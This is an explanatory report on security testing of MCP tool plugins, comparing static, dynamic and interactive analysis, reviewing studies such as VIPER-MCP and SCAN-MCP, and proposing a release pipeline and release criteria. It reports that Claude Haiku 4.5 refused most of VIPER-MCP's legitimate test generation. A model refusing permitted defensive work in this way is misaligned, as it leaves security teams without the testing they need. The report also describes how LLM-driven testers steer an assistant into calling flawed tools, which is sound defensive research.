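No published test appears to measure how well a commercial IAST product finds flaws in MCP servers or other plugins. Datadog's crash fix shows that people run its monitor on MCP servers, but it includes no detection rate. Contrast Security's *Contrast MCP server* describes a plugin that passes IAST findings to a coding assistant, which is a different use of MCP. So a buyer has to rely on general evidence about IAST and on a trial using handlers with known flaws.

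The closest published research is *VIPER-MCP*, from May 2026. Its system covers command injection, path traversal and SSRF. It first uses static analysis to find paths from tool arguments to dangerous functions. An alert may give only a file and a line, so a second pass finds the smallest function that contains that line and links it to a tool. A tester needs that link to know which tool to call, since a server can have many tools (one in the study had 16).

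The system then starts the server with hooks on the dangerous functions that the static analysis found. The hooks record the arguments that reach each function and whether they contain data an attacker could control. Unlike a full IAST monitor, the system doesn't have to follow text through every operation.

A language model writes test requests in ordinary language, and another acts as the assistant that calls the tools. After each attempt, the system scores whether the assistant chose the intended tool and how far the test value got toward the dangerous function. It revises the request if the assistant chose the wrong tool, or the value if it didn't reach the function, and tries again until it triggers the flaw or runs out of attempts.

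The system scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if the assistant called the intended tool, the test value reached the dangerous function and the run produced an observable effect. This is stronger evidence than a commercial monitor collects from a harmless call.

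They also compared the system with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. One, MCPSafetyScanner, uses several AI agents to probe a running server without using the server's code to guide them. The other, Cisco's MCP Scanner, checks tool descriptions and server information, partly with a language model.

| Scanner | Flawed servers missed, out of 130 | False alarms, out of 130 safe servers |
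|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself. The other 63 came from public vulnerability records. The paper attributes the ten misses to flaw types that the system doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, which suggests that all ten were among those 63. If so, VIPER-MCP missed about 16% (10 of 63) of the flawed servers that other people had found.

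VIPER-MCP's lead over the other scanners may also be smaller on those 63 servers. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 flawed servers in total. If all 47 were among the 63, it would have found 75% of them, compared with 84% for VIPER-MCP. The true gap is probably larger, since some of the 47 are likely servers that VIPER-MCP discovered.

Finding no false alarms in a sample of 130 is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The researchers also didn't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands.

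Further experiments removed parts of the system to see how much each one helped:

| Version | Flawed servers missed, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 10 (7.7%) |
| Without the second static pass | 45 (34.6%) |
| Choosing the next request to revise at random, not by score | 53 (40.8%) |
| Without separate revisions of the request and the value | 44 (33.8%) |

Choosing attempts at random hurt performance the most, which supports the case for watching a program from inside. From outside, an attempt that almost reaches the dangerous function can look the same as one that fails immediately. The scores draw on what the hooks record, so the system can build on the better attempt.

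The researchers also varied the models. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the requests, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on which of five models acted as the assistant. Changing the assistant therefore did little to protect the plugins, although all five models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests, the system triggered flaws in at most two servers, because the model refused most of the work. A team that uses a model to generate tests should check for refusals before treating a lack of findings as evidence that its plugins are secure.

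In a sample of 500 servers, the process took about 15 minutes per server on average, and more than 90% finished within half an hour. Static analysis took 83 seconds of the average, and model calls and running the tools took most of the rest. As with other dynamic tests, the server must be able to start in isolation.

In the order desk, VIPER-MCP could look for the flaws in `save_report` and `fetch_invoice`. It would miss the flaw in `find_orders` because it has no rules for SQL injection, and the one in `refund` because it doesn't test authorization. A commercial monitor with suitable sources could also report the flaw in `find_orders`.

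## Combining the tests and deciding when a plugin is fit for release

With standard settings, no single method finds all four flaws in the order desk. A team therefore has to decide which tests to run, in what order, and what to do when the results conflict.

| | Static (SAST) | Dynamic (DAST) | Interactive (IAST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Source code, and rules that treat tool arguments as untrusted | A running copy with test accounts, test data and working services behind it | A running copy, a monitor for its language, and tests that exercise the code |
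| When it can run | On every change, before the program can even start | Once a build starts and can reach its services | Alongside the ordinary test suite |
| What it reports | A path through the code from source to sink | An input and its visible effect | An untrusted value, the sink it reached and the line of code |
| What it misses | Missing checks, runtime settings, and tools registered in ways its rules don't recognise | Code that its calls don't reach, and effects that nobody observes | Code that the tests don't run, and missing checks |

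The next table applies the comparison to the original order desk. The entries come from reasoning about its code and not from test results.

| Flaw | Static | Dynamic | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders`: the filter becomes part of the SQL | Yes, if the rules treat tool arguments as a source | Yes, if the test data include a second customer | Yes, even from a harmless call, if the monitor marks tool arguments |
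| `save_report`: the name can lead out of the folder | Yes, if the analyser follows the path into `write_file` | Yes, if the tester compares the disk before and after | Yes, if the test uses the customer's own order, so that the handler reaches `open` |
| `fetch_invoice`: the check examines only the URL's text | Yes, unless the analyser accepts `looks_private` as a guard | Yes, if an ordinary domain name in the test leads to a private server | Yes, unless the team has registered `looks_private` as a guard |
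| `refund`: nothing checks whose order it is | Only with a rule written for this plugin | Yes, if one test account requests a refund on another's order | Only with a wrapper that compares owners, and the same two-account call |

A team with little time could cover all four flaws by running a static scan with the custom rule and testing `refund` with two accounts. The team would then have only one method for each flaw, so it could miss a gap in the static rule.

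### Studies that ran several methods on the same programs

Mateo Tudela, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues (2020), in *On Combining Static, Dynamic and Interactive Analysis Security Testing Tools*, ran two tools of each kind on 320 Java test cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a web application written for comparing security scanners. Half of the cases contained a real flaw, and the rest only resembled flawed code.

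| Tool | Method | Real flaws found, out of 160 | False alarms, out of 160 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindSecurityBugs | Static | 157 | 107 | 22 minutes |
| Fortify | Static | 139 | 92 | About 20 minutes |
| ZAP | Dynamic | 42 | 8 | 36 hours |
| Arachni | Dynamic | 36 | 0 | 13 hours |
| Contrast Community Edition | Interactive | 160 | 0 | About 3 minutes |
| CxIAST | Interactive | 145 | 0 | About 4 minutes |

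They also scored the tools in pairs, counting an alarm from either tool as an alarm from the pair. Under this rule, adding a second tool can't reduce the number of flaws found or the number of false alarms. Adding Arachni to Fortify raised recall from 87% to 94% without any new false alarms. Adding FindSecurityBugs to Contrast's tool found no new flaws and added 107 false alarms, which contradicts the paper's statement that a pair always improves on each tool alone.

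A monitor is unlikely to get a perfect score on a real plugin. The benchmark is public, so vendors can tune their products to it, and the tools are six years old. A quarter of the cases concern weak randomness, encryption or hashing, which are hard to detect from outside and probably account for some of the dynamic tools' misses. None of the listed flaw types covers whether a user owns a record, so the results don't help in assessing `refund`.

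Studies of whole applications give less clear-cut results. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static testing with two tools | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Free exploration by 62 students, with three hours each | 185 | 165 | 157 |
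| 131 written test cases, carried out by hand | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Dynamic testing with two tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 different flaws turned up with more than one technique. The static tools found by far the most flaws, but the students found more of the severe ones. The dynamic tools were at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them recordings of only six test cases.

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, also found little overlap between testing methods in 12 small web applications written by Claude Opus 4.8. Of 75 confirmed flaws, 28 came only from static testing, 24 only from dynamic testing and 11 only from manual testing. The remaining 12 came from more than one method. Most of the flaws (46) were rated low in severity. The most serious was a secret key in the code that let an attacker forge other users' logins, and only manual testing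 demonstrated the attack. The most serious automated alert, for SQL injection, was false. One person judged all the findings, so another reviewer might have counted them differently.

Neither static nor dynamic testing is better for every kind of flaw. Qadir et al. (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing*, ran nine free tools on 75 real web applications and sorted the results by OWASP's ten categories of web risk. They preferred dynamic testing for four categories and static testing for three. Either method worked for two, and no tool found anything in the remaining one. They judged the tools by the number and severity of vulnerabilities found, which can favour tools that raise many false alarms.

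The lack of overlap between the methods' findings is a good reason to use several of them. It also means that one method often can't confirm what another has found, which matters when a team decides which reports to dismiss.

### Nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared static and dynamic testing on MCP servers. The static part of its toolkit, mcp-sec-audit (March 2026), searches code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. The dynamic part runs the server in a container and sends it hostile arguments while an operating system monitor records the server's files, processes and connections.

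On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it doesn't yet have a JavaScript parser. The dynamic part flagged all nine. This doesn't show that static testing in general fails on JavaScript, since MCP-BiFlow can analyse it and nine servers are too few to support that conclusion.

The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks, because the toolkit counts a server as detected if it shows any risky ability, even one unrelated to the planted flaw. Five of the JavaScript servers all scored 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have just recorded what any such server does when it starts. The experiment can't rule this out because it included no flaw-free servers.

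Huang and colleagues suggest using the static part as a gate that stops any build it rates as a critical risk. Neither part gave that rating to any of their nine servers. The highest score was 65.3, which counts as high, so the gate would have let all nine through. A gate therefore needs the same testing on known flaws as any other analyser. It should also stop a build it can't analyse, instead of giving it a score of zero.

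### Flaws that arise only when tools are chained

Two tools in a plugin may each look acceptable alone but be unsafe together. For example, one tool might write files while another runs commands but refuses a list of dangerous ones. A caller could write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file, because the second tool checks the command it receives but not the file's contents. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why ordinary static analysis misses such flaws. Neither tool's handler calls the other, so the code contains no path between them. The model or the user links them by calling one after the other.

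SCAN-MCP, a system published in November 2026, first has a language model summarise the sources and sinks in each tool's code. The model then assesses, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second. A plugin with n tools has n(n − 1) such pairs, which is 12 for the order desk and 462 for a plugin with 22 tools. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. Finally, the model drafts a test for each remaining chain and predicts its effect.

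SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of them concerned chains. These are candidates, and nobody has confirmed most of them. The researchers tried to reproduce the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand:

| Type of report | Reports in the sample | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 |

For each of the 19 confirmed chains, running the last tool alone from the same starting state did not produce the predicted effect. This is good evidence that these flaws depended on the earlier steps.

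Of the 20 sampled chain reports, 19 were confirmed, but that 95% rate may not hold for all 8,422 reports. The confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and the sample included no reports about servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of all chain reports.

SCAN-MCP also doesn't replace other scanners. On the same 100 servers, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, although only 70 of AI-Infra-Guard's 191 reports were confirmed.

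The order desk also has a chain, since a false total on a seller's invoice can pass from `fetch_invoice` to `refund`. A reviewer can check all 12 pairs of tools by hand to see whether the first tool's result could become an argument of the second, and whether the second would still be safe if an attacker chose that value.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 300 tools across its plugins, and 12 of them are flawed. A scan with 75% recall finds 0.75 × 12 = 9 of the flawed tools. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 288 sound ones, or about 29. Its precision is therefore

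9 / (9 + 28.8) ≈ 24%.

The scan correctly passes nine out of ten sound tools, but three-quarters of its flaw reports are false alarms because sound tools outnumber flawed ones by 24 to 1.

Precision this low also occurs in practice. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) describes Snyk's own benchmark, in which the company's static analyser reported 425 findings in 20 applications. Only 89, or 21%, matched the 108 known flaws. The true precision may be higher, since the list of known flaws may be incomplete.

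Now suppose a second test reproduces 80% of the real flaws it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the sound tools. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give a convenient way to calculate the effect. They apply it to automated judgments of whether attacks on AI models have succeeded, but the arithmetic is the same here. Start with the odds that a tool is flawed, and multiply by each test's recall divided by its false alarm rate:

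12/288 × 0.75/0.10 × 0.80/0.05 = 5.

Among the reports that pass both tests, there are five real flaws for every false alarm, which is a precision of 83%.

The company could also run both tests on all 300 tools and investigate an alarm from either. The table gives the expected results if the two tests' errors are independent.

| Reports the company accepts | Real flaws, out of 12 | False alarms | Precision |
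|---|---|---|---|
| All reports from the scan | 9 | 28.8 | 24% |
| Only those that both tests support | 7.2 | 1.4 | 83% |
| Those from either test | 11.4 | 41.8 | 21% |

Noumi and colleagues point out that a second test adds less if it shares a blind spot with the first, for example because both accept `looks_private` as a guard.

The second test is useful for sorting the reports, but dismissing every report it can't reproduce would discard 1.8 of the nine real flaws on average. About 6% of the unreproduced reports are real (1.8 out of 29.2), more than five times the rate of real flaws among tools that the scan never flagged (3 out of 262.2, or about 1%).

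Strict filtering also lost real flaws in SCAN-MCP, where it raised precision on the 100-server sample from 32% to 83% but removed 44 of the 168 flaws that the researchers confirmed without it. Some reports also remained unconfirmed because the test environment lacked a login or a storage service. In OpenMRS, a rule that accepted static findings only if another technique supported them would have kept one of 823 flaws.

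Noumi and colleagues recommend recording "could not be evaluated" as a separate outcome. For plugin reports, three labels are enough:

- Reproduced: the second test caused the predicted effect.
- Refuted: a reviewer can point to the code or setting that prevents the flaw.
- Unresolved: the test failed to run, or ran without showing the effect.

The team should fix the reproduced flaws first and close only the refuted reports. Somebody then has to examine the code behind the unresolved reports, starting with those that involve money, commands or other customers' data.

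### An order of work from code change to release

OWASP advises teams to build all three methods into their development pipeline (the automatic steps between a code change and a release), but doesn't specify an order. It makes sense to start with the quick tests and let their results guide the slower ones:

1. Run the static scan on every change, with rules that treat tool arguments as untrusted. It usually takes only minutes.
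2. Run the schema and authorization tests on every change. They call the server directly with values just outside each limit, and use two accounts for every tool that accepts an order number or similar identifier.
3. Repeat those tests with a monitor switched on and its sampling rate at 100%. Add successful calls for any branch that leads to a file, query, command or web request.
4. Run the dynamic scan on an isolated copy of each version intended for release. Start with the tools that the earlier steps flagged, then cover the rest.
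5. Have a person review the unresolved reports, the business rules and the pairs of tools.

Somebody should also review a new plugin's parameter inventory and permissions before the developers write much code, because an unnecessary tool is easiest to remove then.

The dynamic scan comes late because it is slow. In the 2020 study, ZAP took 36 hours and Arachni took 13 to run the 320 test cases, which is too long to repeat after every change. Some runs also never finish on their own. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally took under an hour but once ran for six because one of its tools had no limit. Each tool needs a time limit, and the team should record any run that reaches it as incomplete.

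A test that did not run properly can easily look like a clean result. Noumi and colleagues report that dynamic scanners often lose their login and then test only the public part of an application, while the traffic still looks normal. They also describe AI agents that finish without writing the expected results, so the next step skips a whole class of flaws. The pipeline should therefore stop if any result is missing, and should repeat an ordinary signed-in call at the end of each scan to check that the scanner is still logged in.

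Noisy rules also need attention, because a single rule can produce most of a tool's false alerts. In the OpenMRS study, one dynamic tool's path traversal rule produced 2,537 of its 2,862 alerts. Of that rule's alerts, 2,484 were false and the other 53 pointed to flaws other than path traversal. Leaving out the rule's alerts would have raised the tool's precision from 9% to 69%. A team that switches off such a rule has to test for the flaw another way, for example by comparing the disk before and after each call.

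### Repairing a flaw and testing the repair

If the two-account test fails because `refund` never calls `own_order`, the fix belongs in the handler. A warning in the tool's description or a check in the chat application would not remove the cause.

Several reports can share one cause. In OpenMRS, three reported flaws on three pages came from the same search function. The two dynamic tools raised 787 correct alerts for only 23 different flaws. Grouping the reports by cause before starting repairs makes it easier to fix the code in the right place.

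The developer should then search for the same mistake elsewhere. For `refund`, this means examining every handler that accepts an order number, using the static rule that requires a call to `own_order`. The search should cover every argument of every tool. The MCP project's Git server, for example, checked the repository path but not the list of files passed to `git_add`.

The test that revealed the flaw becomes a regression test, which the team runs on every later change. The developer should confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A test that passes on both versions may not reach the flaw.

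One passing test is weak evidence of a good repair, because the developer may have blocked only the input in the original report. Some of the repairs that Shi and colleagues examined were still exploitable. The tester should therefore try variants that keep the cause but change the details:

| Flaw | Variants to try |
|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | A cancelled order, an order number sent as text, the same action through another tool |
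| Path traversal | Another notation for the same path, a linked folder, the name of an existing file |
| SSRF | A redirect, a domain name that points to a private address, another notation for the same address |
| SQL or command injection | Every other argument that reaches the same query or command, and values saved by an earlier call |

If possible, someone other than the developer should choose the variants, since the developer may repeat the assumption that caused the flaw.

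After that, the team should rescan the whole plugin and repeat its other tests. A repair can introduce new flaws, as happened with fetch-mcp 1.1.0, or break ordinary use, for example by rejecting refunds on a customer's own orders. If the flawed version was already in use, someone should search its logs for refunds on orders that did not belong to the customer.

### Release criteria a reviewer can check

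OWASP's advice on insecure plugins doesn't define when a plugin is ready for release. It refers developers to a separate OWASP list of API security risks, because most plugins are web APIs. The criteria below are based on the plugin advice and specify evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The inventory includes every parameter of every tool | A comparison with the tool list from the release build and with the handlers in its code |
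| The server enforces its schemas | Rejected direct calls with values just outside each limit and with undeclared fields |
| Each customer can reach only their own records | A two-account test for every tool that accepts an identifier, with a successful call on the customer's own record |
| Sensitive actions need approval | A test without approval, after which the simulated payment service has received nothing |
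| The static rules and the monitor recognise this plugin's tools | Reports on the original, flawed handlers, which the team keeps as test cases |
| The tests reached the dangerous operations | A record of at least one monitored call to each file, query, command and web request in the code |
| The dynamic scan was complete | An ordinary successful call to every tool, and a list of any runs that failed or reached their time limit |
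| Permissions match the inventory | Failed attempts to change data through the read-only account and to reach internal services from the plugin's network |
| Every report has a decision | A repair with its regression test, a specific reason for refuting the report, or a named person who accepts the risk until a stated date |
| The results apply to this release | The same version number or file fingerprint in the test records and on the release, with fixed versions of its dependencies |

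A reproduced flaw should block the release if it lets a caller run commands, move money or access another customer's data. For less serious flaws, the team can accept the risk for a limited time, as long as someone is responsible for fixing them.

A company that buys a plugin without its source code can't check the static results or the coverage of dangerous operations itself, but it can ask the supplier for that evidence. If the supplier doesn't provide it, the company should treat those criteria as unmet and either run the plugin in isolation with few permissions or choose another one.

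Approval should cover only the version and permissions that the reviewer examined. If a plugin gains a new parameter, a wider database account or an updated dependency, the reviewer should recheck the criteria that the change affects. Adding a fifth tool to the order desk would create eight new ordered pairs of tools to check for chains, even if the code of the other four didn't change.
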